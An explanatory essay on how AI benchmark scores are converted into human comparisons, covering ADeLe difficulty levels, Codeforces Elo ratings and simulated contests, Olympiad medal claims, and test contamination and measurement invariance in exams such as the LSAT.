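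ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. Another, "atypicality", rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a familiar one. The last, "volume", rates how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale's rubric describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three sample questions for each level. One well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but it is level 0 for working with numbers.

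Rating 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales by hand was impractical, so the researchers had GPT-4o do it. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people on each question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then run a model on all the questions and see how its success rate falls as the level rises. For each scale, they keep only the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating, so that the ability measured by that scale is likely to be the main obstacle. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates and take the level where it crosses 50 per cent as the model's ability. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, scores 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, which means it has an even chance of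 answering a question at that level correctly.

Unlike an average, this score doesn't depend on how many questions of each difficulty a test contains. Llama got 62 per cent of the natural-science questions right. If someone added 500 copies of every level 5 question, its average would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Adding or removing people from a comparison group wouldn't change the score either, since the calculation uses only one model's answers. The ratings also predicted a model's success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than rival methods did, which is good evidence that the levels reflect real differences in difficulty.

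Levels 1 to 5 on the knowledge scales correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. After looking at international figures on education, Zhou and colleagues estimated, as a rule of thumb, that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question of level *l*, which means one in ten at level 2 and one in a hundred at level 3. They extended this rule to the other scales so that level 3 would be equally rare in reasoning and in knowledge. They did not test the rule by giving the questions to a sample of people.

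### Estimating the whole world's results

Romero and colleagues try to put actual human results behind the rule. They took text-only questions from five sources that publish how many people got each question right:

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, an international school survey | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, a mathematics and science survey | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
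| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Several groups, the two largest of about 97,000 and 145,000 people | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a British health study | 168,415 adults who took a two-minute reasoning test | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test set for language models | 189 adults in the US and UK | 401 |

These people are far from representative of humanity. Many are schoolchildren, the UK Biobank volunteers were aged 40 to 69, and about three-quarters of the 97,000 people in the main ICAR group lived in the United States. The researchers used language models to guess the results for everyone else.

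In one PISA question, pupils are given a formula that relates the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and must work out how fast he walks if each step is 0.80 metres long. Nineteen per cent got it right. The researchers gave a model the question, the 19 per cent figure and a description of the pupils, and asked what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly in 2025. They told it to allow for differences between countries, access to schooling, forgetting, illness and the decline of mental ability with age. Five models made such estimates, using 27 wordings of the request.

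Suppose a model answers 3 per cent. Romero and colleagues turn the share *p* into a level with the formula

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *B* is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. Three per cent is one person in 33, so the level is the power to which the base must be raised to make 33. With base 10, that is 1.52. With base 5.1 it is 2.15, and with base 32 it is 1.01. The question and the people are the same in all three cases. A larger base packs more rarity into each level, so the question needs fewer levels.

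The paper also contains a second version of the formula, *L* = log_*B*(√*B* / *p*), which adds half a level to every question. It would put the 3 per cent question at 2.02, 2.65 or 1.51, depending on the base. The extra half comes from a stricter definition in ADeLe, which places a question at level 2 if a random sample of 100 people would include somebody who can answer it 95 per cent of the time. For that to happen, about 3 per cent of people must be able to answer it. Romero and colleagues adopt the plain version as their refinement of ADeLe, but use the square-root version, in base 10, to test ADeLe's levels. ADeLe's rule of thumb puts the same question at 2.52, so anyone who quotes a level should say which formula produced it.

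Both groups describe this as a ratio scale, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3. Ratios only make sense if the zero is fixed, and adding the half level moves it. A question that 3 per cent of people can answer and one that 0.09 per cent can answer are at levels 1.52 and 3.05 in the plain version, so the second is twice as hard. With the half level added, they are at 2.02 and 3.55, and the second is only 1.75 times as hard. "Twice as hard" therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of whether to add the half level, although "one level harder" has a clear meaning either way.

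Equal steps on this scale also show only how much rarer success becomes. That is useful to know, but nobody has shown that each tenfold drop in the number of people who succeed stands for the same increase in ability. If ability follows a normal curve, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it adds half a level in base 10, while moving from three to four standard deviations above it adds 1.6 levels. The scale therefore enlarges gains near the top, which percentiles shrink.

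### A different base for each ability

If ADeLe's rule of thumb were right, success would become ten times rarer with each level on every scale. Romero and colleagues checked this by averaging the estimated difficulty of the questions at each rated level and drawing a straight line through the averages. A slope of 1 would confirm base 10. The slope for knowledge was 0.71, which gives a base of 10^0.71, or about 5.1. These are most of their results, with the drop in success that each base implies:

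| Scale | Fitted base | How many times rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 100 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 9 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 |

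ADeLe's rule predicts 10,000 in every row. A level 5 in comprehension is far less rare than a level 5 in volume, so comparing the two without correction would be misleading. Romero and colleagues conclude that some of ADeLe's levels need to move up or down, and that comprehension and spatial reasoning need harder questions at the top.

That may be right, but noisy ratings can also flatten the slope, even when the rubric is sound, because some easy questions end up with high levels and some hard ones with low levels. The fits can also be fragile. On the scale for modelling other minds, the slope came out negative, as if people found the more demanding questions easier. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4.

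The lines also start at odd points. Read literally, the line for knowledge implies that only about 10 per cent of humanity can answer a typical level 1 question, which is supposed to need an elementary-school education. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to the hardest questions in each group, which may partly explain this. The language models may also have underestimated people's abilities.

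### How good are the guesses?

Nobody can check an estimate for the whole world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on groups whose results they already had. They gave a model the results of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to predict the results of everyone who took the test.

The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

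For two of the tests, the paper gives a baseline, which is the error from assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup. That error is about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The models roughly halved it on ICAR, but on TIMSS two of the five barely beat the baseline and the other three did worse. All five were also worse at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty. The test was also fairly easy, because each subgroup was part of the larger group that the model had to predict. Going from British volunteers to all of humanity is a much larger extrapolation.

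A small error in percentage points can also be a large error in levels, especially for the rare successes the scale is meant to measure. Being 3 points out hardly matters for a question that half of all people can answer. For a question that 3 per cent can answer, the same error could give an estimate of 6 per cent, which is level 1.22 instead of 1.52, or an estimate of zero, which has no level.

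The models' estimates of results for the whole world varied widely. On the TIMSS questions, the estimates by DeepSeek's model differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, and those by the other four models differed by 43 to 45. If the estimates were all lower than the pupils' results, a question that half the pupils answered correctly could be answered by 41 per cent of the world according to DeepSeek's model, and by about 6 per cent according to the others. In base 10, these shares correspond to levels 0.4 and 1.2.

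Cultural distance makes the estimates worse. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters by how well the models did. In a mostly Western and English-speaking cluster, which included the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates correlated with the real results at about 0.59. In the other cluster, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost no help in predicting which questions were hard there. The researchers see this as a sign that the method fails predictably, which is better than failing at random. But it is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent all living people, most of whom live outside the English-speaking world.

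The scale has the least evidence behind it at the top. In base 10, level 5 means that one person in 100,000 could answer the question. Even a sample as large as PISA's, with 400,000 to 450,000 pupils, would be expected to contain only four or five such people, and PISA's questions were meant for ordinary 15-year-olds. ReliabilityBench had 189 participants, so the smallest share above zero it could record was one in 189, or level 2.3. Multiple-choice questions have an even lower limit, because a quarter of people will get a four-option question right by guessing. Without a correction for luck, such a question can't be above level 0.6. The scale's ratings for very rare abilities come entirely from the rubrics and the language models' guesses.

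A system's level also differs from its place among people. Perhaps one person in a thousand can answer a question about Basque grammar, and a different one in a thousand can answer a question about kidney dialysis. A system that can answer half of such questions in every subject is at level 3, but it knows more than any of those people.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* similarly judged the estimates for the whole world too fragile to use for now. It used the same human data but compared the models only with the pupils who took TIMSS at 13 or 14. It defined a good student, at about the top fifth, as a hypothetical pupil who answers every question that at least 20 per cent of real pupils got right and fails all the others. No real pupil is so consistent, but the comparison uses measured results and needs no guesses about people who weren't tested.

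The same analysis shows that ADeLe also has an upper limit. At least one model has now passed level 5 on every group of scales, but the set has no questions rated above 5. The scores of the strongest models therefore depend on how reliably they answer questions that are well within their reach. Harder questions would fix this for a while, but it would be hard to test enough people to confirm that one in a million can answer them. The scale itself stops at level 9.9 in base 10, which is a problem that only one of the little over eight billion people alive can solve. A problem that no living person can solve has no level, even if a machine solves it.

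## Contest ratings, ranks and medals

Chess players and competitive programmers have ratings based on their results against other competitors. AI companies quote such ratings for their models too, most often from Codeforces, a website that holds frequent programming contests. Entrants have a few hours to write short programs that solve a set of problems, and the site checks each program automatically against hidden tests. Entrants earn more points for faster solutions and lose points for failed attempts.

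A step on a rating scale has a fixed meaning, unlike a step in percentile. But people earn their ratings by entering contests, while most AI ratings come from simulations that researchers run after the contests, and the setup of the simulation can change the rating by hundreds of points.

### What a rating predicts

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess, and Codeforces adapted it for contests with thousands of entrants. An Elo-type rating is a number, inferred from contest results, that predicts how likely one competitor is to beat another. If A's rating is *R*_A and B's is *R*_B, the chance that A finishes above B is

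1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

Two people with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of beating the other. A 200-point lead raises the chance to 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead to 91 per cent, or odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

The predictions depend only on the difference between two competitors' ratings. If everyone's rating rose by 1,000 points, every prediction would stay the same, so a competitor rated 2000 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1000. In Stevens's terms, the scale has equal steps but no true zero.

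### Rating a model that never entered

Researchers can rate a model without entering it in a contest. They run the model on a past contest's problems, score its answers by the contest's rules and see where it would have finished. They then find the rating that predicts that finish.

For a model with rating *r*, the formula gives each entrant's chance of finishing ahead of it. Adding up these chances over all the entrants gives the number of people who should finish ahead:

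expected number ahead = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *r*_i)/400)),

where *r*_i is the rating of entrant *i*. A computer tries values of *r* until this number matches the number of people who really did better.

Suppose 100 people enter a contest, all rated 1500, and ten of them beat the model. The equation becomes 100 / (1 + 10^((*r* − 1500)/400)) = 10. The power of ten must therefore equal 9, and *r* = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 1882. Other finishes in the same contest give these ratings:

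| People ahead of the model | Rating |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1500 |
| 25 | 1691 |
| 10 | 1882 |
| 5 | 2012 |
| 1 | 2298 |

Moving up nine places, from ten people ahead to one, adds 416 points to the rating, while moving up 25 places from the middle adds only 191. A single lucky or unlucky problem can therefore change a rating near the top a great deal. If nobody finishes ahead, the equation has no solution, because the formula never gives anyone a zero chance of winning. Researchers have to add a rule for that case, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect.

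### From AlphaCode to o3

AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in 2022, was an early system to face Codeforces problems. It wrote up to a million candidate programs for each problem and used hand-designed rules to choose ten to submit. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The same paper gives ratings for OpenAI's own models, several of which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers:

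| System | Rating | Percentile | How it produced its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | Without extended reasoning |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | With extended reasoning |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | The same, after further training |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | o1 with extra training on programming problems |
| o1-ioi, filtered | 2092 | 96th | The same, rejecting programs that failed the published tests |
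| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th | The same, with a fuller method of choosing what to submit |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th | More training, with a learned score to choose submissions |

The three o1-ioi rows show how much a rating depends on the system around the model. Choosing its answers more carefully added about 400 points without changing the model.

OpenAI's researchers used 12 contests from Division 1, the hardest tier, including some that were open to everyone. All were held in late 2023 or 2024, after the models' training data ended, and the researchers checked that the problems had not appeared in training. They gave each model the single rating that best explained all its finishes. When they tested this method on human competitors, it recovered their known ratings.

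Each model could make ten submissions per problem, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed the full tests. Human entrants see only the results of preliminary tests during the contest, though in Division 1 these usually match those of the full tests.

According to the table of per-problem results, o3's ten submissions for each problem were chosen from a pool of 1,162 programs. On one problem, which a person rated 1700 would solve about half the time, nine of the 1,162 were correct. Ten chosen at random would have had an 8 per cent chance of including a correct one, but when the learned score was used to choose them, the fourth submission was correct. On a much harder problem, rated 2900, 690 of the 1,162 programs were correct. A person with o3's rating would almost never fail the easier problem. The rating of 2724 therefore applies to o3 with a large computing budget, and is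 a poor guide to the quality of a single answer.

Time was another difficulty, because a model can attempt every problem at once. OpenAI's researchers gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. They say this choice was conservative, because o3's real thinking time on a very large cluster of computers would have produced a higher rating. They also left out one contest with an interactive problem, in which a program must exchange messages with the judge, because it was inconvenient to grade. Models are bad at such problems, so leaving it out may have raised the rating, but probably not by much.

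OpenAI concluded that o3 would rank among the top 200 active competitors on Codeforces. The best human competitors were still well ahead, solving more than 85 per cent of the problems in the contests they entered.

### Rating by the difficulty of the problems

A second method estimates a model's rating from the problems it solves, without using the standings. After each contest, Codeforces gives every problem a rating, such that an entrant with the same rating has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) treat each problem as an opponent. They take the chance that a model rated *r* solves a problem rated *d* to be 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400)), and choose the *r* that best fits the model's passes and failures. They also assume beforehand that ratings follow a normal curve, which stops a handful of results from producing an extreme rating.

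Leaving that assumption aside, a model that solves five of ten problems rated 2000 has a rating of 2000, and one that solves nine has a rating of about 2382.

Unlike a simple pass rate, this method corrects for the difficulty of the problems. The OpenAI model o4-mini-high solved 75 per cent of the problems that called for a technique named "two pointers" and 37 per cent of those that called for a data structure named a "segment tree". But the segment-tree problems were far harder, and the model was much stronger at them, with a rating of 2495 compared with 1923 for two pointers.

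The two methods gave very different ratings for o4-mini. OpenAI reported 2719, which would place it in the top 0.1 per cent of competitors, while Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave the high-effort version 2116, in the top 1.5 per cent. The method of estimation explains only part of the gap, because the test conditions also differed. OpenAI allowed several attempts and let the model run its programs before submitting them, whereas Zheng, Cheng and colleagues allowed one attempt and no tools.

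They estimated that the medium-effort version's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. They attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools, which let a model fix a program that fails to run, or write a slow but reliable solution and check its own answers against it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the gap also includes any difference between the medium-effort version and the one that OpenAI tested.

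None of the tested models solved any problem rated above 3000 in one attempt, but o4-mini-high solved about half of the problems rated between 2000 and 3000.

Removing the time limit for models makes the comparison with people simpler, but not entirely fair. A problem's rating reflects how often people solve it during a contest, when they have limited time and other problems to solve. A model working without a time limit has an advantage that this method does not correct for.

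Ratings also fell on newer contests. o4-mini-high dropped from above 2300 to around 1900, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points in a few rounds. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that contest organizers had begun to set problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, to stop people from using the models to cheat. If so, ratings from 2024 and 2025 compare a model with people on different kinds of test. In other evaluations, a similar drop can mean that a model saw the older problems in training. To avoid this, the team collects problems as contests begin.

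### Choices that move the rating

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a rating of 2029 for its model R1 in early 2025 and 1530 for the same version later that year. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to explain such differences. They collected 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025 and rated five models by the standings method. On eight of the contests, they varied one condition at a time.

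| What they varied | Largest difference in rating | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Order of right and wrong submissions | 394 | Qwen3 235B, one contest |
| Division of the contest | 1,122 | DeepSeek v3.1, Division 2 against Division 4 |
| Repeating the same test | 349 | MiniMax-M2, average over eight contests |

Each failed attempt before a correct one lowers the contest score. A person submits one program at a time and sees the result before trying again, but a model can write several at once, so the researcher has to choose their order. The penalty ranges from nothing if the correct program comes first to the maximum if it comes last. The largest resulting difference in rating was 394 points, but the usual effect is smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1 the average difference was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. Averaging over more contests won't remove this bias if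 the researcher always puts the correct program first, because that raises the rating in every contest.

Luck matters more in a single contest. DeepSeek v3.1's rating for one Division 1 contest differed by 1,348 points between a run in which it solved one problem and a run in which it solved none. Division 1 problems are so hard that solving even one puts an entrant above many strong human competitors. Averaging over more contests reduces this error, so a rating based on 40 contests is much more reliable than one based on two. The 1,122-point difference between divisions is also uncertain, because Zheng, Dong and colleagues used only two contests from each division.

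They also wrote their own tests with the help of language models, because Codeforces keeps its official tests private. Incomplete tests could let wrong programs pass and inflate the ratings, but this would happen under every condition and so affect the comparisons less. They advise fixing the order of submissions and the choice of contests, running each model several times and reporting all of it.

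### A rating from 2026 and its hidden ceiling

Stronger models have replaced o3 since its release in 2025. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full contest-by-contest record for a recent model. The model, from the chip company Nvidia, is small, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers tested it on 40 contests from January to July 2025, with eight attempts per problem. In the run without tools, its ratings averaged about 2320 but ranged from 1882 to 3830.

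Some of this spread is real. An earlier, smaller Nvidia model had a rating above 2600 in one contest and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing. People's results vary too, but rarely by that much.

The way ratings are calculated also adds to the spread. The new model finished first in ten of the contests, but none of them gave it a rating above 2260. It got a higher rating, 2312, for finishing 355th among 909 entrants in a Division 1 contest. In one Division 2 contest, it finished 47th without tools and second with them, and its rating was 2202 both times.

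This is probably because the calculation stops about 100 points above the highest-rated person in the contest. Division 2 contests usually admit people rated up to 1900 or 2100, and the model's best ratings there cluster around 2000 and 2200. Similarly, in *When Elo Lies*, two different models both got exactly 1500.5 in Division 4, which admits people rated up to 1400. Models may therefore appear to do worse in easy contests partly because the ratings they can get there are limited.

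The Nvidia model's ratings average about 2760 on the 11 contests that were open to the strongest competitors and about 2150 on the other 29.

The higher figure is probably closer to the model's strength, but Yang and colleagues seem to have ignored how long the model took. In their table, a problem solved without a failed attempt earns its full starting points, as if the model had submitted the answer the moment the contest began. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues say that this assumption raises the rating by 200 to 300 points. Correcting for it would lower the model's rating in the open contests to roughly 2500, which would still put it in the top 1 or 2 per cent of Codeforces users.

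This rating is for a small model that anyone can download, so it is a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026. Those systems' results also vary greatly with how people use them. In *Solvita*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems. It solved 40.0 per cent when it answered once and 82.4 per cent when they built it into a system of four cooperating programs that plan, write, test and attack each solution. Anyone who quotes a rating for GPT-5.4 would have to say which setup they had rated.

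### Who the competitors are

A Codeforces percentile compares a model with people who enter contests on Codeforces, which leaves out professional programmers who have never entered one. The problems are short, self-contained puzzles with a correct answer, and many of the people who solve them for fun are students. A rating above 99.8 per cent of contestants therefore doesn't show that a model is better at programming than the same share of all programmers.

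A model's percentile among Codeforces users depends on which users are counted. OpenAI compared its models with active competitors only, and put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark built on Codeforces problems, gives percentiles for everyone with a public rating in November 2024, including people who tried the site and left, and there 808 is at about the 31st. About 15 per cent of the users in that table have ratings below 480. Removing them would lower GPT-4o to about the 19th percentile, which accounts for more than half of the difference. The two sources agree near the middle, where a rating of 1258 is at the 62nd percentile in one and the 63rd in the other.

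A top-200 rank at the 99.8th percentile implies that OpenAI compared o3 with roughly 100,000 people. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues put the active community at about 170,000.

Contest organizers suspect that some entrants now secretly use AI. If so, a model's rank in recent contests partly compares it with other models. Human ratings from before about 2023 are less likely to be affected, but the problems from those contests have been public for years and are probably in the models' training data.

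A system's percentile depends on the people it is compared with. OpenAI's o1-ioi reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces with its full strategy. In 2024 it entered the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils, and finished at the 49th percentile. Each country sends its four best pupils to the IOI, so the average contestant is an extremely good programmer for their age.

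### What a medal means

A medal places a contestant within a broad band of ranks. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), at most half of the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The IOI uses the same proportions. Gold is harder to win at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). More than 70,000 students enter its regional rounds each year, and usually only the top four teams of three at the World Finals get gold, or about one student in 6,000.

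The organizers set the medal boundaries after seeing everyone's scores, so a gold medal is a norm-referenced result. When a company announces "gold-medal performance", it means that its model scored at least as high as the lowest human gold medallist, which places the model somewhere in the top band but doesn't give its exact rank.

At the 2025 IMO, the boundary for gold was 35 points out of 42. Google and OpenAI both announced scores of exactly 35, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. The Nvidia model later got the same score. Who marked the work differed:

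| System and contest | Result | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
| OpenAI, IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI |
| Nvidia, IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | One of the model's developers, with a language model marking one problem |
| Nvidia, IOI 2025 | 439 of 600 | Computers running the official tests |
| Nvidia, ICPC World Finals 2025 | 10 of 12 problems | Computers running the official tests |

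Marking matters much more in mathematics than in programming, because an Olympiad answer is a written proof and somebody has to decide whether it is complete. Yang and colleagues had one of their co-authors, who won gold at the 2015 IMO, mark the proofs. He gave the first one full marks despite noting several small slips, including a step that cited the wrong inequality. An official marker might well have done the same, but the co-author had a stake in the outcome.

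Their second proof solved a geometry problem through pages of algebra that they thought a person would struggle to check. A language model marked it using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and gave it seven points. The total score was exactly on the gold boundary, so losing one point on any proof would have meant silver. The claim of gold therefore depends on one AI system's judgment of another's proof. The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for Google's result.

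The programming medals don't have this weakness, because a program either passes the official tests or fails them. Readers do need to know how many attempts the model had, how long it took and how much computing power it used. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, Google's system solved ten of the twelve problems and OpenAI's solved all twelve, both within the contest's five hours but outside the official standings. The Nvidia model solved ten after the contest, when the problems were already public.

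The perfect scores that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced at the 2026 IMO fall between these cases. The time limit and withheld problems made the conditions much closer to a real Olympiad than Nvidia's were. But the companies reported the scores themselves, so how far a reader can rely on them depends partly on who marked the proofs. Full marks are a stronger claim than gold and harder to reach through generous marking, because every proof has to be complete.

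### Live entry and simulation

OpenAI has reported both live and simulated results on the six problems of the 2024 IOI, so the two can be compared directly. In its live entry, o1-ioi had ten hours and up to 50 submissions per problem, the same limits as the human contestants. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of each problem and used its selection strategy to decide which to submit. It scored 213 of 600 points. Choosing submissions at random would have scored about 156.

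*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports that, in a test after the contest, o1-ioi scored 362 points with a limit of 10,000 submissions instead of 50, just above the gold boundary of about 360. This shows that its output included correct programs, but not that it could have won gold. No contestant may submit 10,000 programs, and the hard part is knowing which one is right.

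The second result is better evidence. A later version of o3 scored 396 points within the limit of 50 submissions, which its developers chose from about 1,000 programs per problem. They also checked that the contest took place after the model's training data ended. Still, they ran the test after the problems and the gold boundary were known, and they could have revised their method before publishing. In a live entry, they would have had to accept whatever score they got, as they did with the 213.

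Researchers can repeat a simulated contest, which is an advantage over a live one. A live contest gives a model a single run, and in the tests by Zheng, Dong and colleagues the same model's average rating changed by as much as 349 points from one run to the next. One live medal or failure could therefore be partly luck. People have the same problem to a lesser degree, and they solve it by entering many contests, which also makes their Codeforces ratings reliable. A model could do the same if the organizers allowed it to enter openly.

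## Whether an exam measures the same thing in a person and a model

Every placement described so far assumes that a score means the same thing whoever earns it. If a law-school applicant and a language model both score 161 on an entrance test, the comparison treats them as equally good at whatever the test measures. Test designers say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same ability in the same way in two groups. They have long checked for this when comparing, for example, native speakers with people who learned the language later, and some of their methods also work for machines.

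### Equal ability, unequal answers

The condition is about test-takers of equal ability. If θ stands for ability, a question treats groups A and B alike when, at every value of θ,

P(right answer | θ, A) = P(right answer | θ, B).

People of equal ability should have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A question that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning ("item" is test designers' word for a question).

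Suppose a maths test has 41 questions, and one of them asks how many balls a cricketer bowls in four overs and three balls. An over is six balls, so the answer is 27. A researcher picks 100 pupils in England and 100 in Finland who each got 30 of the other 40 questions right, so the two groups are about equally good at maths. 18 of the English pupils and 69 of the Finnish pupils get the cricket question wrong. The sum is easy for both groups, and the question mostly tests whether they know what an over is.

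The pupils must be matched for ability, because if the English pupils were better at maths, they would do better on most questions even if every question were fair. On average, Finnish pupils score about half a mark lower on the cricket question than equally able English pupils. Ten such questions would lower their scores by about five marks, and a percentile chart based on English pupils would place them too low.

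The method is harder to apply to an AI system. One model isn't a group, so researchers need many models, or many runs of the same model, to estimate how often it gets a question right. The matching also relies on the rest of the test, so if a model had memorised all 41 answers, its score on the other 40 questions would be inflated too, and no single question would stand out. The method can find an odd question on a sound test, but it can't show that the whole test is unsound. Researchers would have to check that by looking at what the model had seen beforehand and how it took the exam.

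### Questions the model may have seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. OpenAI checked for it before publishing GPT-4's exam results in 2023. Its researchers removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. If any of the three turned up, they counted the question as contaminated. They then estimated what the score would have been from the clean questions alone. These are some results for the version of GPT-4 that could read only text:

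| Exam | Share of questions matched | Score on the full test | Score estimated from clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 39% | 161 (83rd percentile) | 167 (95th) |
| GRE, quantitative | 35% | 157 (62nd) | 161 (75th) |
| GRE, verbal | 25% | 166 (97th) | 165 (96th) |
| SAT, maths | 7% | 700 (89th) | 690 (89th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 (given as 90th) | 298 (given as 90th) |

The version of GPT-4 that could also read images did worse on the LSAT questions that matched its training data, the reverse of what one would expect if it had memorized the answers. It got 25 of the 39 matched questions right, and 51 of the other 61.

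Having seen a question is unlikely to make GPT-4 worse at answering it, so the matched questions were probably of a harder kind. *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) reproduces results from the AGIEval benchmark, on which GPT-4 got only 34 per cent of the LSAT's analytical-reasoning questions right, against 86 and 88 per cent on the other two kinds. Analytical-reasoning questions were puzzles about ordering or grouping things, and the LSAT of the time had about 23 of them. If about 17 of those were among the matched questions, that alone would explain most of the gap. This is a guess, because OpenAI's tables don't sort the matched questions by type, but the 167 may be higher mainly because the remaining questions were easier.

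OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect, because removing the matched questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them. Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024), in *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, interpret the LSAT result the same way. That is fair for exact copies, but the search was crude, as OpenAI acknowledged. It would miss a reworded question, while a stock phrase such as "which one of the following most accurately expresses the main point" is long enough to trigger a match by itself. The search also ignored the answers, so a match shows only that the question was in the training data. All the essay questions on one English literature exam matched, yet GPT-4 got only 39 per cent of the marks.

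Near copies of test questions are a harder problem. Mitchell argues in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that a system may have trained on similar questions and be relying on familiar patterns instead of general reasoning. She also warns about shortcuts, which are accidental clues in the test. One AI system that seemed to recognise skin cancer was partly recognising rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours.

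Rewording a question can help show whether a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes an experiment by Erik Arakelyan and colleagues, who gave six models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second. For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies "Sweat built up upon his face". They kept only the pairs that the models had judged correctly, then paraphrased the second sentence. On sentences that weren't in the training data, the models changed up to 58 per cent of their answers. A person who understood the first version would hardly ever do that, so the original scores meant something different for the models than they would for people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 58 per cent figure may not apply to current ones.

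Shultz and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by using a private test of short, mildly funny stories with yes-or-no questions. Its publisher keeps it private because clinicians use it to assess patients with brain damage. Forty healthy adults got 93.1 per cent right. GPT-4 answered 82 of 88 questions correctly (93.2 per cent) and replied to the other six that the story didn't specify. Half a mark for each of those six would raise its score to 96.6 per cent. Neither score differs reliably from the human one.

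That is good evidence that GPT-4's reading ability didn't depend on having seen the test, but weaker evidence that the test measured the same thing in GPT-4 and the adults. The adults listened to each story and had to answer from memory within five seconds, whereas GPT-4 had the full text in its prompt, so the test partly measured the adults' memory.

### The same paper under different conditions

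A person sitting a closed-book exam has to know the material by heart, and examiners take that as a sign of years of study. A model trained on textbooks and past papers is more like a candidate with a library. Ma and colleagues called GPT-4's approach "cramming". AGIEval reported that on questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, GPT-4 scored 94 per cent in English, compared with 69 for the average person, but 11 per cent on fill-in maths questions, compared with 73. It attributed the difference to how much training text there was for each subject and how much reasoning each required. People cram too, so the objection matters only if knowledge is a worse guide to a model's other abilities than to a student's.

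Some questions also lose their images when given to a text-only model. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI replaced each image with a tag and a meaningless filename when it tested the text-only GPT-4, and a common wrong answer on the statistics exam was that there was no graph. This makes the model look worse than it is. For written questions, OpenAI described the images in words, which may have made the model look better than it is, because describing a graph involves some of the interpretation that the question is meant to test.

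Models are tested on only some sections of other exams. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 77 per cent on the Advanced Sommelier exam, but that score covers only "theory knowledge", and human candidates also have to taste wine.

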